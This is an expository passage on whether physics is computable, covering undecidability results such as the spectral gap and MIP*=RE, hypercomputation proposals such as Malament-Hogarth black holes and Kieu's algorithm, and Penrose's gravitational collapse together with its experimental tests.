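*The Standard Model on a finite bosonic lattice with continuum Weyl fermions* (Hsu, 2026) and *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (Witten, 2026) put only the force fields on a lattice. They fill in the fields between the lattice points and let the fermions move in continuous space, so the unwanted partners never arise. Witten then asks whether a computer could carry out the calculation. For each configuration of the force fields, the fermions contribute a complex number to the weight. A program can approximate its size and phase from the eigenvalues of operators that don't bring the partners back. The calculation is therefore computable in principle for a finite volume and a fixed spacing.

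Such a model may be hopelessly slow in practice. Monte Carlo methods need positive weights that can serve as probabilities, but the weights here are complex numbers. Craig describes his construction as "one of principle, rather than practice". He and Hsu both leave open whether the lattice theories approach a continuous theory as the spacing shrinks. The Standard Model thus has computable versions at fixed spacings, but no proven effective approximation to a continuous version.

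Practical simulations exist for chiral theories with one dimension of space. Lootens and Singh (2026, *Simulating a chiral gauge theory*) simulated a model whose left-moving particles have charges 3 and 4 and whose right-moving particles have charges 5 and 0. The model is consistent because 3² + 4² = 5² + 0². They calculated a value of 1.002 for the central charge, a measure of how many kinds of massless motion remain at large scales, which is close to the predicted value of 1.

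In *Chiral Gauge Theory on a Computer*, Cohen, Farnsworth and colleagues (2026) calculated the energy levels of a chiral model with charges 3, 4 and 5 on a laptop. They included only states below a certain energy. The error fell roughly as the inverse cube of that limit, so doubling the limit cut the error to about an eighth. They could check this against the model's exact solution. Neither team used Monte Carlo sampling, so the complex weights didn't matter.

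### Gravity

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is a classical theory with continuous equations. Physicists solve them numerically to predict, for example, the gravitational waves from two merging black holes. As with fluids, a program should be able to approximate a solution to within any requested error for as long as the solution stays smooth. This expectation does not cover the singularities that the theory predicts inside black holes, where its equations break down.

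No established theory describes how gravity works at the scales where quantum effects matter, so nobody can say whether its laws have effective approximations. Aaronson warns that quantum gravity might be harder to simulate than the Standard Model. A successful computer model of the known laws therefore can't establish the bold thesis, which covers every physical process.

### Computable at all and computable efficiently

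Ziegler distinguishes the plain physical Church-Turing thesis from an efficient form, which adds that a Turing machine can compute in polynomial time whatever a physical system can compute in polynomial time. The 2⁵⁰ amplitudes are a problem only for the efficient form. Feynman wanted an exact simulation on a computer whose size grows only in proportion to the volume of space and time it simulates, and he considered exponential growth "against the rules".

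A quantum computer can come close to meeting that condition. It represents 50 qubits with 50 qubits of its own, and the number of operations per time step grows in proportion to the number of interactions. It doesn't have to list the amplitudes, but each run ends with a measurement that gives only one sample of the results. Computer scientists generally expect that no classical program can do the same in polynomial time for every quantum system. If they are right, the efficient form of the thesis is false for Turing machines, although a version for quantum computers could still be true. The plain form is unaffected, because a quantum computer computes the same functions as a Turing machine.

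The energy available inside the universe sets a different kind of limit. Vazza estimates that encoding the visible universe down to the Planck length would take 8.9 × 10¹⁰⁸ ergs, but the visible universe contains only about 2.7 × 10⁷⁸ ergs.

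## Undecidable questions about systems that a computer can run

Even if a program reproduces every step of a process exactly, we may not be able to use it to determine where the process ends up. The standard example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A two-by-two block of live cells never changes, a row of three flips forever between horizontal and vertical, and a five-cell pattern called a glider travels diagonally across the grid.

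A few lines of code can take any finite starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life a million steps forward. Yet no program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever stop changing. This is because complete computers can be built out of Life patterns, with gliders as signals. For any program, there is therefore a pattern that runs it and stops changing only if the program halts. As with the halting problem, running a pattern can show that it stops changing but can't, in general, show that it never will. A universe with these rules would satisfy the bold form of the physical Church-Turing thesis but violate the super-bold form, which covers questions about the unlimited future.

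### Building a computer into a physical system

Perales-Eceiza, Cubitt and colleagues (2024), in *Undecidability in Physics*, review many results of this kind about physical models. Most of the proofs use the same method:

1. Choose features of the system to represent the tape, head and internal state of a universal Turing machine.
2. Show that the system's laws turn each configuration into the one that the machine would reach next.
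3. Arrange for halting to have some lasting effect, such as sending a particle into a certain region.
4. A program that could predict this effect for every starting state would solve the halting problem, so no such program exists.

In 1990, Cristopher Moore applied the method to a single particle bouncing in a box that contains flat and parabolic mirrors. The particle's position stores the tape. In outline, each time the particle crosses a certain square inside the box, the digits of one coordinate give the symbols to the right of the head, and the digits of the other give those to the left. The mirrors move the head by one cell by stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other, which shifts the digits much as the doubling map does. Virtually every question about the particle's long-term behavior is undecidable, including whether it will ever reach a given part of the box.

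The box is finite, but the undecidability depends on the particle having an exact position and unlimited time. Moore's particle is unpredictable in a stronger sense than an ordinary chaotic system. Exact starting data would let a program forecast either system at any chosen time. But even with that data, no program could determine in every case whether Moore's particle ever reaches the region, because that question covers infinitely many times.

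### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a material is the energy needed to lift it from its lowest energy state to the next. It largely determines how the material behaves at low temperatures. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (2015), Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf proved that no program can determine from a description of the forces between particles whether a material has a gap.

Cubitt and colleagues considered particles on a square grid. Each particle has a fixed number of possible states and interacts only with its nearest neighbors, by the same rule everywhere. A model is gapped if its ground state is unique and the energy gap above it stays larger than some fixed positive value as the grid grows without limit. It is gapless if the energies just above the ground state merge into a continuous range in that limit. For every whole number n, Cubitt and colleagues constructed an interaction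 that makes the model gapped if a universal Turing machine halts on input n, and gapless if the machine runs forever.

A ground state doesn't change over time, so Cubitt and colleagues used an idea of Feynman's to encode the machine's entire history in it, as a superposition of all the steps of the computation. The interactions add a little energy if the machine halts. For a single copy of the machine, this energy shrinks toward zero as the grid grows, so it is too small to affect the gap. They therefore added a layer of square tiles with marked edges, designed by Raphael Robinson, that can cover the plane only in a pattern that never repeats. The pattern contains squares whose sizes are the powers of 4, and each square runs its own copy of the machine. If the machine halts, it does so in every large enough square, and the total added energy grows with the area of the grid. This raises all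 the states that contain computations far above a simple state with energy 0, which leaves a gap. If the machine never halts, the states that contain computations keep the lowest energies, and a gapless system that Cubitt and colleagues attached to them ensures that there is no gap.

The theorem applies only to an infinite grid, because the energy levels of a finite one are the eigenvalues of a finite matrix, which a program can calculate to any accuracy. It also requires exact forces, because the input n is encoded in the binary digits of a number in the interaction. An experimenter who can set that number to one part in a billion can distinguish only inputs of up to about 30 binary digits, and a finite table could list the right answers for all of those. The theorem still matters for large finite samples, because a grid too small for the machine to finish has the same energies as one whose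 machine never halts. A material could therefore look gapless at every size anyone tests but have a gap at a larger size.

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap in One Dimension* (2018) extends the theorem to chains of particles. No set of tiles forces a never-repeating pattern in one dimension, so the ground state instead contains markers that divide the chain into segments. If the machine halts, the segments are just long enough for it to finish, and the chain is gapless. If the machine runs forever, the chain has a gap of at least 1.

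A very small change to this construction can remove its undecidability. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, add an energy penalty ε for each marker and prove that the question then becomes decidable for this family of chains, however small ε is. The energy that a segment gains by having a marker falls so steeply with length that a segment of six sites gains at most 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. For long segments, the penalty therefore exceeds the gain, and a program only has to check chains up to a length that depends on ε. The spectral gap problem as a whole remains undecidable, because it still includes the original chains. But in a real chain, a tiny error of the right kind would break the link between the gap and the halting problem.

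These results don't show that the spectral gap of any material physicists study can't be calculated. The problem is decidable for some restricted classes of systems, such as chains of qubits in which all the interactions between neighbors can reach their lowest energy at once.

### Heat, fluids and entangled particles

An isolated system of many interacting particles usually thermalizes, meaning measurements on a small part of it settle at the values expected for its temperature. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved in 2021 that no program can determine in every case whether a chain of quantum particles will thermalize. The result holds even if all neighbors interact by the same rule and the particles start out unentangled. It concerns measurements averaged over unlimited time in a chain of unlimited length.

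A particle like Moore's also appears in results about fluids. In 2021, Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow without viscosity that acts as a universal computer. The undecidable question, as Perales-Eceiza and colleagues give it, is whether a particle carried by the flow from a given point will ever enter a given region. Because the flow never changes, the particle's exact position has to store the whole computation. This flow exists in a curved three-dimensional space with distances chosen to suit the construction, but a version for ordinary space followed in 2023. *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry* then extended the idea to viscous fluids in certain curved spaces.

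Terence Tao had proposed fluid computers for a different purpose, to produce a singularity. A machine made of fluid would do this in a finite time if it kept building smaller and faster copies of itself. In 2016 he showed that this works for a modified version of the Navier-Stokes equations. The 2026 proofs that the original equations can produce singularities used other methods.

Another undecidable question concerns games like the one in Bell's theorem, which Alice and Bob can win more often if they share entangled particles. In 2020, Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved that no program can find the pair's best success rate for every such game, even roughly. They showed how to turn any program into a game that Alice and Bob can win with a probability as close to 1 as they like if the program halts, but with a probability of at most 1/2 if it runs forever. The theorem is called MIP* = RE because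 it proves that two classes of problems are the same. RE contains the problems, such as the halting problem, for which a search will eventually confirm every yes answer. MIP* contains those for which a referee with limited computing power can check a yes answer by questioning players who share entanglement.

This result doesn't require an infinite grid, but it allows the players to share any amount of entanglement. If they have a fixed number of qubits, an algorithm can calculate their best success rate to any accuracy. An algorithm that could also calculate how many qubits players need to get close to the best rate in each game would therefore solve the halting problem. So the number needed grows faster than any computable function of the size of the game. An experimenter whose players never won more than half of the rounds couldn't tell whether the program runs forever or the players just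 need more qubits.

Ji and colleagues' theorem also answered the question of whether two ways of describing Alice and Bob as separate in quantum theory always give the same best success rate. In the first, each has their own quantum system. In the second, they share one infinite system, but the order of their measurements makes no difference. One program can search for strategies of the first type on larger and larger systems, which gives a rising lower limit on the best success rate. Another can calculate a falling upper limit for strategies of the second type. If the two best rates were always equal, the limits would always converge, and the programs together would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the two descriptions must give different best rates for some games.

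### What noise and limited memory change

Perales-Eceiza and colleagues conclude from these cases that any undecidable problem "must necessarily conceal an infinite somewhere", whether in the number of particles, the precision or the time, because a finite problem is always decidable. They regard undecidability as a feature of the mathematical model, not of the physical system. This seems right for any laboratory sample, which has a limited size and a limited number of distinguishable states. We can't yet say the same of the universe, because nobody knows whether space is infinite.

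Long-run averages can be as hard to compute as yes-or-no answers. Suppose we arrange Moore's mirrors so that the particle stays in the left half of the box until the machine halts and in the right half from then on. Over an unlimited future, the share of time it spends on the right is 1 if the machine halts and 0 if it doesn't, so no program can calculate this share from the starting position. Stefano Galatolo, Mathieu Hoyrup and Cristóbal Rojas found a stronger example, a computable law of motion that has no computable invariant distribution. An invariant distribution describes a system's long-run statistics by spreading probability over the possible states in a way that the motion leaves unchanged.

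Julia sets are an example from pure mathematics. The rule z → z² + c turns one complex number into another, and its Julia set is the boundary between the starting points that stay within a limited distance of 0 and those that escape to infinity. Mark Braverman and Michael Yampolsky proved that for some computable values of c, no program can draw this boundary to every requested accuracy. A program can always draw the boundary together with everything inside it, but it can't always calculate how close the boundary comes to certain points in the interior.

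Noise removes much of this difficulty. Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Rojas proved in 2012 that if small random disturbances affect a system confined to a limited region, a program can calculate its long-run statistics. Roughly speaking, the noise blurs all detail finer than its own size, so the program can divide the region into cells narrower than the disturbances, calculate the probability of moving from each cell to every other, and work out how often the system visits each one. With disturbances of a nanometer in a box one meter wide, each coordinate can store only about 30 binary digits, and Moore's particle loses the rest of its tape.

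Braverman, Rojas and Jon Schneider later generalized this to any system that can carry only a limited amount of information from one moment to the next. They proposed that a computer with not much more memory than the system can predict its long-term behavior. A deterministic system that can carry only M bits has at most 2ᴹ distinguishable states, so it must start repeating itself within 2ᴹ steps, like an orbit calculated in a fixed number format. This makes its long-term behavior predictable in principle, but the result helps little in practice when M is 10²³. Noise does not necessarily have the same effect in an infinite system, because Péter Gács designed an infinite cellular automaton that corrects its own errors and can compute reliably despite a small, constant rate of them.

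Computation under noise has a curious limit as the noise disappears. Asarin and Collins, in *Noisy Turing Machines*, study machines in which every symbol on the tape has a probability ε of changing at each step. For any fixed ε above zero, a program can calculate the probability that the machine accepts its input to any requested accuracy. It follows all possible runs for long enough that the chance of a later acceptance becomes negligible. But as ε approaches zero, the same machine can come ever closer to solving the halting problem:

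1. The machine runs the program in question on three copies of the tape and corrects errors by majority vote.
2. On a separate blank tape, a head moves steadily to the right until it meets a symbol that the noise has written. This takes about 1/√ε steps, so it serves as a timer.
3. If the program halts before the timer stops, the machine answers "halts". If the timer stops first, it answers "runs forever".

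For every program, the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as ε approaches 0. This doesn't solve the halting problem. With ε at 10⁻¹², the timer stops after about a million steps, and a program that halts after a trillion steps will almost certainly get the wrong answer. No algorithm can compute how small ε must be for any given program, and no one can run a machine at the limit itself.

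### Questions that are decidable but have unprovable answers

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check, has statements it can neither prove nor refute. This is his first incompleteness theorem, and his second is that such a theory can't prove its own consistency. Unprovability in this sense is a property of a single statement relative to a chosen theory, whereas undecidability is a property of an infinite family of questions and doesn't depend on a theory.

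If a question is undecidable, no theory that proves no falsehoods can settle every case of it. Suppose such a theory could prove or refute "this pattern will stop changing" for every starting pattern in the Game of Life. A program could then answer the question for any pattern by listing the theory's proofs until it found the relevant one, which is impossible because the question is undecidable. So for any such theory, some patterns never stop changing although the theory can't prove it. Perales-Eceiza and colleagues cite an explicit example, a Turing machine with 7,910 internal states that the standard axioms of mathematics (ZFC) cannot prove to run forever.

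The reverse implication fails for another property of materials, as Shiraishi shows in *Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026). Three magnets on a triangle are frustrated if each tends to point in the opposite direction to its neighbors, because at least two must point the same way. A system is frustration-free if some state gives every interaction its lowest energy at once. Shiraishi asks whether a system of particles on a square grid is frustration-free at every grid size.

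If we fix the number d of states that each particle can have, the question is decidable. The condition for a grid of any given size is a set of polynomial equations in the numbers that describe the interaction, and the number of these unknowns doesn't depend on the size of the grid. David Hilbert proved that infinitely many such equations can be reduced to finitely many. So there is a size L(d) such that every system that is frustration-free at that size is also frustration-free at all larger sizes, and a program that contains L(d) only has to check a grid of that size.

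Shiraishi also constructs a system that is frustration-free exactly if ZFC is consistent. The construction uses tiles that can cover the plane only if a Turing machine searching for a contradiction in ZFC never finds one. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove that the system is frustration-free.

These two results are compatible because no program can calculate L(d) for every d. A correct decision program exists for each d, just as either "print 0" or "print 1" correctly records whether a single atom decayed. But for the d of Shiraishi's unprovable system, ZFC can't prove that any particular number is large enough to serve as L(d).

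### From incompleteness to the claim that the universe cannot be a simulation

Some physicists have drawn a much larger conclusion from these theorems. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that it is logically impossible for the universe to be a computer simulation. Besides Gödel's theorems, they use Alfred Tarski's theorem that no such theory can define truth for its own sentences, and Gregory Chaitin's limit on proving that strings are complex. Their argument has four steps:

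1. A complete theory of quantum gravity, from which space and time emerge, would be a formal theory, with axioms and mechanical rules of proof. It would be consistent and include arithmetic.
2. By the theorems of Gödel, Tarski and Chaitin, some truths that the theory can express have no proof within it. Faizal and colleagues suggest that these include facts about the microscopic states of particular black holes.
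3. Physics must account for every truth. The theory therefore needs an addition, an "external truth predicate" that identifies the missing truths and that no program can generate. They call this non-algorithmic understanding and treat undecidable results, such as those on the spectral gap and thermalization, as evidence that it operates in nature.
4. A simulation is an algorithm, so it can reproduce only the part of reality that the original theory captures. The universe contains more than that, so it isn't a simulation.

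Step 4 infers "not producible by an algorithm" from "unprovable in the theory", which doesn't follow. A simulation calculates the next state from the present one, and this requires no proof about its future. Evan Redden makes this reply in *Provability vs. Execution*, with the Game of Life as his example. Its rules give rise to undecidable questions, but a computer can still apply them at every step. If step 4 were valid, nobody could run the Game of Life on a computer. Whether a certain cell is alive at step 1,000 is always provable, because the calculation itself is a proof. Only statements about an unlimited future, such as "this pattern never stops changing", can be unprovable, and they describe no event that the program fails to produce.

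Redden adds that the Church-Turing thesis counts against hypercomputation in nature. This argument is circular because the physical version of the thesis is what is in dispute, but his main point doesn't depend on it. *Undecidability Does Not Kill Simulation*, an online essay, makes the same distinction between limits on deciding questions about a system and limits on running it.

Step 2 also has problems. Faizal and colleagues define the truths of their theory as sentences that are true of the whole numbers, so Gödel's theorem implies that some arithmetic statements in it are unprovable. They don't derive an unprovable statement about a black hole. Chaitin's theorem applies to statements that a particular string is complex, but they misstate it as making every sufficiently complex sentence undecidable. A theory that includes arithmetic can prove "n = n" for any number n, including one with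 a million patternless digits.

The evidence in step 3 doesn't support a truth predicate in nature either. A piece of metal can have a spectral gap without solving the spectral gap problem, and no experiment has measured a property of an infinite grid.

Smith and Stocks (2026), in *The Meta-Theory of Everything and The Retreat into Mysticism*, accept that a formal theory of quantum gravity would be incomplete but reject the proposed remedy. They object that Faizal and colleagues never explain what non-algorithmic understanding is or how it works, and call it "a promissory note issued against an unidentified bank". They think physicists should accept that some questions have no answer within a theory and keep improving their approximations. This is a reasonable attitude to incompleteness, but it does not address the inference about simulation.

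*Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (Khan, 2026) was more sympathetic. The original paper drew on John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can grasp truths no algorithm can prove. Khan worried that readers would take the non-algorithmic element to be human thought, and he urged Faizal and colleagues to state that it belongs to nature itself.

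Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) agreed. In their answer, they claim that nature realizes unprovable truths in the same way that it realizes solutions of Einstein's equations, whether or not anyone knows them. They say that reality either contains non-algorithmic structures as well as algorithmic ones or is inconsistent, and they choose the first option because an inconsistent reality makes no sense. But a world can also be consistent and run entirely by an algorithm even though no formal theory proves every truth about it. The Game of Life is an example. In their answer, they don't consider this possibility or address the difference between proving truths about a system and running it.

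## Hypothetical processes that outdo a Turing machine, and what could count as evidence

Some questions about the Game of Life are undecidable, and the game gives us no way to answer them. Refuting even the modest form of the physical Church-Turing thesis would take a device that people can use to compute a specific function that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example is a halting device, which takes any program and input and, after a finite time, correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever". Jack Copeland coined the word "hypercomputer" for such systems in the 1990s (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak 2018, *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis*).

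### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

An ordinary computer would have to wait forever to confirm that a program never halts, and most proposals try to fit this endless wait into a finite time. An accelerating machine would take half a second for its first step, a quarter of a second for its second, an eighth for its third and so on, and would complete infinitely many steps in one second. It could then answer a halting question as follows:

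1. The machine writes 0, for "runs forever", in an output cell.
2. It simulates the program in question. If the program halts, the machine changes the 0 to 1.
3. After one second, the user reads the cell.

The cell changes at most once, so it has a clear final value. If the machine flipped it at every step, the rules would not determine its value after one second. *On the Possibilities of Hypercomputing Supertasks* argues that machines of this kind involve a contradiction, which special rules for problems like halting do not remove. It is hard to find a contradiction in the output cell itself, but the rules leave the position of the head undefined because there is no last step.

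Known physics stops the machine long before that. If the head crosses a cell one millimeter wide at each step, it would have to move faster than light from the 39th step onward. Smaller cells postpone the problem, but at the 169th step a one-kilogram machine would exceed the limit on computing speed mentioned earlier, which is about 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second for that mass.

In 2001, the mathematician E. B. Davies described a machine that builds a smaller and faster copy of itself, which builds a still smaller copy, and so on. This would work in a Newtonian world with infinitely divisible matter. In ours, if each copy is half the size of the last, the 30th copy of a machine ten centimeters wide would be the size of an atom.

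Newtonian gravity also allows infinitely many events in a finite time without any shrinking parts. Zhihong Xia proved in 1992 that five point masses can fly apart to infinity in a finite time. Four of them form two orbiting pairs, and the fifth shuttles between the pairs. The members of each pair draw ever closer together, which releases energy that speeds up the fifth mass, so it completes infinitely many trips in that time. Warren Smith outlined a proof in 2006 that, because of such motions, a Turing machine cannot simulate Newtonian point masses. The proof assumes unlimited speeds and bodies of zero size, which can release unlimited energy. Smith also found that a Turing machine can simulate the motion once the laws include certain relativistic effects.

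### A computer outside a black hole

General relativity allows two clocks to disagree by any amount. Itamar Pitowsky and Mark Hogarth saw that a computer might therefore run forever while an observer waits only a finite time. A Malament-Hogarth spacetime contains a path of infinite duration that lies entirely in the past of some event, and an observer can reach that event in a finite time by their own clock. *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* describes an artificial example from 1994, in which Hogarth removed one point from flat spacetime and stretched the distances around it.

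Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, proposed a more natural setting, a slowly rotating black hole. Such a hole has an outer horizon, from behind which nothing returns, and an inner horizon further in. Their design works like this:

1. A computer orbits the hole forever and simulates the program in question.
2. An observer falls into the hole along a carefully chosen path. He passes the outer horizon and reaches the inner one after a finite time on his own clock.
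3. If the program halts, the computer sends a coded signal after him. However late the computer sends it, the signal arrives before he crosses the inner horizon.
4. If he receives a signal, he works out when the computer sent it and repeats the calculation up to that point, to rule out a false alarm. If he reaches the inner horizon without a genuine signal, the program runs forever.

Neither the observer nor the computer needs rockets, so both stay in free fall. The observer could also use this arrangement to learn whether the standard axioms of mathematics contain a contradiction, by having the computer derive one theorem after another. Etesi and Németi point out that nearly all functions would still be out of reach, because the counting argument about programs also applies to descriptions of experiments.

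A black hole with neither rotation nor electric charge would not work, because the observer would inevitably hit the central singularity before late signals caught up with him. A charged hole would work as well as a rotating one, but Etesi and Németi chose rotation because rotating holes probably exist in nature. In a rotating hole the singularity is a ring, and *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) notes that the observer can avoid it and that the tidal forces are negligible.

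The weak point of Etesi and Németi's proposal is the inner horizon, because the observer learns that a program runs forever only on reaching it. A signal that a program has halted may arrive earlier, but an ordinary computer can also detect halting. At the inner horizon, the observer receives in a finite time everything that ever falls in from outside. *Dynamical behavior of black-hole spacetimes* (2019) reports that the energy density of this radiation grows without limit there. The computer can allow for this effect on its own signals, but it cannot control the starlight that also falls in.

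*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) adds several quantum obstacles. Black holes evaporate, so the computer doesn't have unlimited time. A black hole with the mass of the sun would last about 10⁶⁷ years. Surrounding the hole with radiation at its own temperature could keep it from evaporating, but the computer would then sit in that radiation too. In any bath of particles at a fixed temperature, a particle energetic enough to destroy the computer eventually turns up. The expected wait grows exponentially with the energy the computer can survive, so it may be immensely long, but it is still finite. A computer with a finite life can't distinguish a program that never halts from one that would have halted after the computer was destroyed.

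The same problem affects anti-de Sitter space, another Malament-Hogarth spacetime. There the computer travels outward and the observer stays put, but the computer feels a constant temperature all the way and eventually burns up. (Our own universe, whose expansion is accelerating, doesn't have this shape.)

Even in flat spacetime, an observer can gain time by accelerating, as in the story of the twin who returns from a space voyage younger than her sister. But an accelerating observer feels heat. Borsten and Kim calculate that an observer who can survive a temperature T can speed up a computer by a factor α with

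ln α ≤ πTτ,

where τ is the time that passes for the observer, in units that make Planck's and Boltzmann's constants 1. At room temperature, this allows a factor of up to about e to the power 10¹⁴ within a single second. The limit is absurdly generous, but any finite factor leaves the halting problem unsolved.

Some of these obstacles are less secure than others. Borsten and Kim's argument that the observer cannot cross the inner horizon relies on a proposed principle of quantum gravity, that no signal can pass into the region beyond, though they also cite classical calculations in which spacetime becomes too rough there for a smooth crossing. Penrose's strong cosmic censorship conjecture would rule out realistic Malament-Hogarth spacetimes more directly. It says, roughly, that in any realistic spacetime the complete state at one time fixes everything that happens, a condition that all Malament-Hogarth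 spacetimes violate. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) shows the converse, that every spacetime that violates the condition is Malament-Hogarth in a generalized sense.

### Kieu's quantum search for solutions

The physicist Tien Kieu proposed a hypercomputer that needs no unusual spacetime. His target was Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to determine whether a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a whole-number solution. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that this problem is undecidable. Kieu's method has four steps:

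1. Give each unknown in the equation its own quantum oscillator, whose energy comes in whole numbers of units called quanta. A state with 3 quanta in the first oscillator and 5 in the second stands for x = 3, y = 5.
2. Design forces that make the energy of each such state equal to the square of the difference between the two sides of the equation. The lowest energy is then 0 if the equation has a solution, and at least 1 if it has none.
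3. Put the oscillators in the lowest-energy state of a simpler system, and slowly change the forces into those of step 2. By the adiabatic theorem of quantum mechanics, the system stays in its lowest-energy state if the change is slow enough.
4. Count the quanta and check whether they solve the equation.

The forces would have to be extremely precise. The smallest solution of x² = 61y² + 1 with positive y has x = 1,766,319,049. An error of one part in 10¹⁸ in the coefficient 61 would make the two sides differ by about 3 there, so the solution would no longer have energy 0.

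A more basic difficulty is knowing how slowly the experiment must run. If a program could calculate a sufficient time for every equation, it could also simulate the experiment for that long and solve Hilbert's tenth problem by itself. Kieu proposed testing the results instead. He argued that once a state turns up with a probability above 1/2, it must be the lowest-energy state.

Warren Smith refuted this in 2006 with small systems in which a wrong state appears with a probability above 99.999 percent. Boris Tsirelson had already argued in 2001 that the algorithm doesn't work. Computability theory also gives a general reason to expect failure. A program should be able to simulate a run of any given length, ignoring states with so many quanta that they hardly contribute. If Kieu's test were reliable and every equation eventually passed it, the program could apply the test to its simulated runs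 and decide whether any given equation has a whole-number solution. Matiyasevich's theorem rules out such a program.

### Davis's objection and Copeland's reply

*Practical Intractability* (2012) names the logician Martin Davis as the best-known critic of hypercomputation. Davis objected that such proposals produce uncomputable results only because they start with uncomputable numbers. His objection applies to the particle whose mass encodes χ and the coin whose bias does, but not to the black hole, where the computer, the program and the orbits can all be computable and the extra power comes from unlimited time.

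In an online exchange with the philosopher Toby Ord, Davis (2004, *reply to Toby Ord re hypercomputation*) grants that some unknown process might compute the uncomputable. But he thinks that Turing's model covers every device built according to the laws of physics as we understand them, so going beyond it would take an "astounding" discovery, and the burden of proof lies with those who expect one. His example is a black hole that fits infinite time into an observer's finite life.

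Copeland replies that the question is empirical. In *Physical Uncomputability*, Copeland (2017) argues that strong support for the original Church-Turing thesis does not show that the physical world must be computable, and that physics could turn out to be uncomputable even in a finite universe. *The Church-Turing Thesis* calls the modest form "unsettled", although none of the proposed machines has been shown to be physically realistic. Whether the black hole design would count as a counterexample depends partly on what "compute" means. Copeland and colleagues say it would compute the halting function on several modern accounts of physical computation, but not if computing means following an algorithm in the classical sense.

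Davis and Copeland agree that hypercomputation is possible as far as anyone knows, so they differ mainly over how seriously to take it. The failures described above favor Davis, because each scheme relies on something that a better theory removes, such as unlimited speeds, point masses or black holes that last forever. But the search for such schemes has been useful in a way that Ord (2004) predicted. He suggested working out what a ban on hypercomputation would imply for the rest of physics, and Borsten and Kim's limit is a result of this type.

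### Penrose's uncomputable collapse

The mathematician Roger Penrose expects uncomputability to enter physics at the point where quantum theory relies on chance. In his proposal, the collapse of the quantum state to a single result is a real process that gravity causes. An object in a superposition of two places would curve spacetime in two ways at once, and Penrose thinks that such a state is unstable. It lasts for about

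τ = ħ/E,

where E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the two arrangements of mass. For a water droplet with a radius of a thousandth of a millimeter, displaced by more than its own width, τ is about a tenth of a second. For a single proton it is millions of years.

Penrose adds that the theory behind the collapse, which nobody has yet found, will be uncomputable. He needs a law that governs the results in a definite, uncomputable way, because randomness alone doesn't help a machine to compute a given uncomputable function.

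His reason for expecting one comes from mathematics, not from experiments. The argument, which John Lucas made famous in 1961, applies Gödel's theorem to mathematicians:

1. Suppose that an algorithm F captures all the methods by which human mathematicians establish truths, and that they can know F to be sound, meaning that it never proves a falsehood.
2. Gödel's theorem supplies a statement that F can't prove if F is sound, but that is true in that case.
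3. The mathematicians know that F is sound, so they can see that the statement is true.
4. They have established a truth that F can't prove, which contradicts the first step.

The standard objection is that this rules out only an algorithm that mathematicians know to be sound. Their methods could follow an algorithm too complicated for anyone to recognize or check, or one that sometimes makes mistakes. Turing noted the second possibility in 1948, when he limited the argument to machines that may never give a wrong result. Gödel himself concluded from his theorem only that either the mind surpasses every finite machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve. He thought the first more likely, on philosophical grounds.

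Copeland and colleagues also object that the argument proves too much. A machine with a built-in halting device still has truths it cannot prove, so if the four steps work for ordinary algorithms, they also show that mathematicians surpass this machine. The same holds for a machine that can answer halting questions about machines of that kind, and so on without end. The argument therefore does not support a theory in which collapse has some particular uncomputable power, because it would also rule out that theory as an account of mathematical understanding.

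Penrose concludes that the brain does something no Turing machine can do, and that this is the key to explaining consciousness. Copeland and colleagues regard this as a serious empirical hypothesis, but say there is "not a shred of empirical evidence" for it.

### Tests of gravity-related collapse

Experiments can test whether the collapse happens without determining its laws. The physicist Lajos Diósi had earlier arrived at a similar formula for the collapse time, in a model where collapse jostles particles at random. Jostled charged particles emit faint X-rays, which a sensitive detector could pick up. The strength of the effect depends on how widely each particle's mass is spread out, because concentrated mass makes E larger and collapse faster.

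Sandro Donadi and colleagues looked for this radiation with a germanium detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy and found no sign of it. They reported in 2021 that the mass of a nucleus would have to be spread over at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, about ten times as far as the quantum state of a nucleus in the crystal extends. This ruled out the simplest version of the model, in which the quantum state sets the spread. In 2022, the Majorana Demonstrator, an experiment in South Dakota built to look for a rare radioactive decay, raised this minimum almost tenfold. In 2025, the XENONnT team, which runs a dark matter detector at Gran Sasso, raised it another fivefold.

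Diósi's model remains viable only with a larger spread, which has no independent justification. Penrose's proposal is harder to test this way. He gives a lifetime for superpositions but no detailed account of the motion during collapse, and without random jostling there need be no X-rays. A direct test would be to put a small object into a superposition of two places and check whether it collapses as quickly as Penrose predicts. The objects physicists have put into such superpositions so far are much too light for this test.

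Detecting the collapse would not show that it is uncomputable. In Diósi's model the results are random with computable probabilities, so a computer could simulate them by sampling. To support Penrose's further claim, results would have to depart from the Born rule in some pattern, and he has not specified one.

### What finite evidence can show

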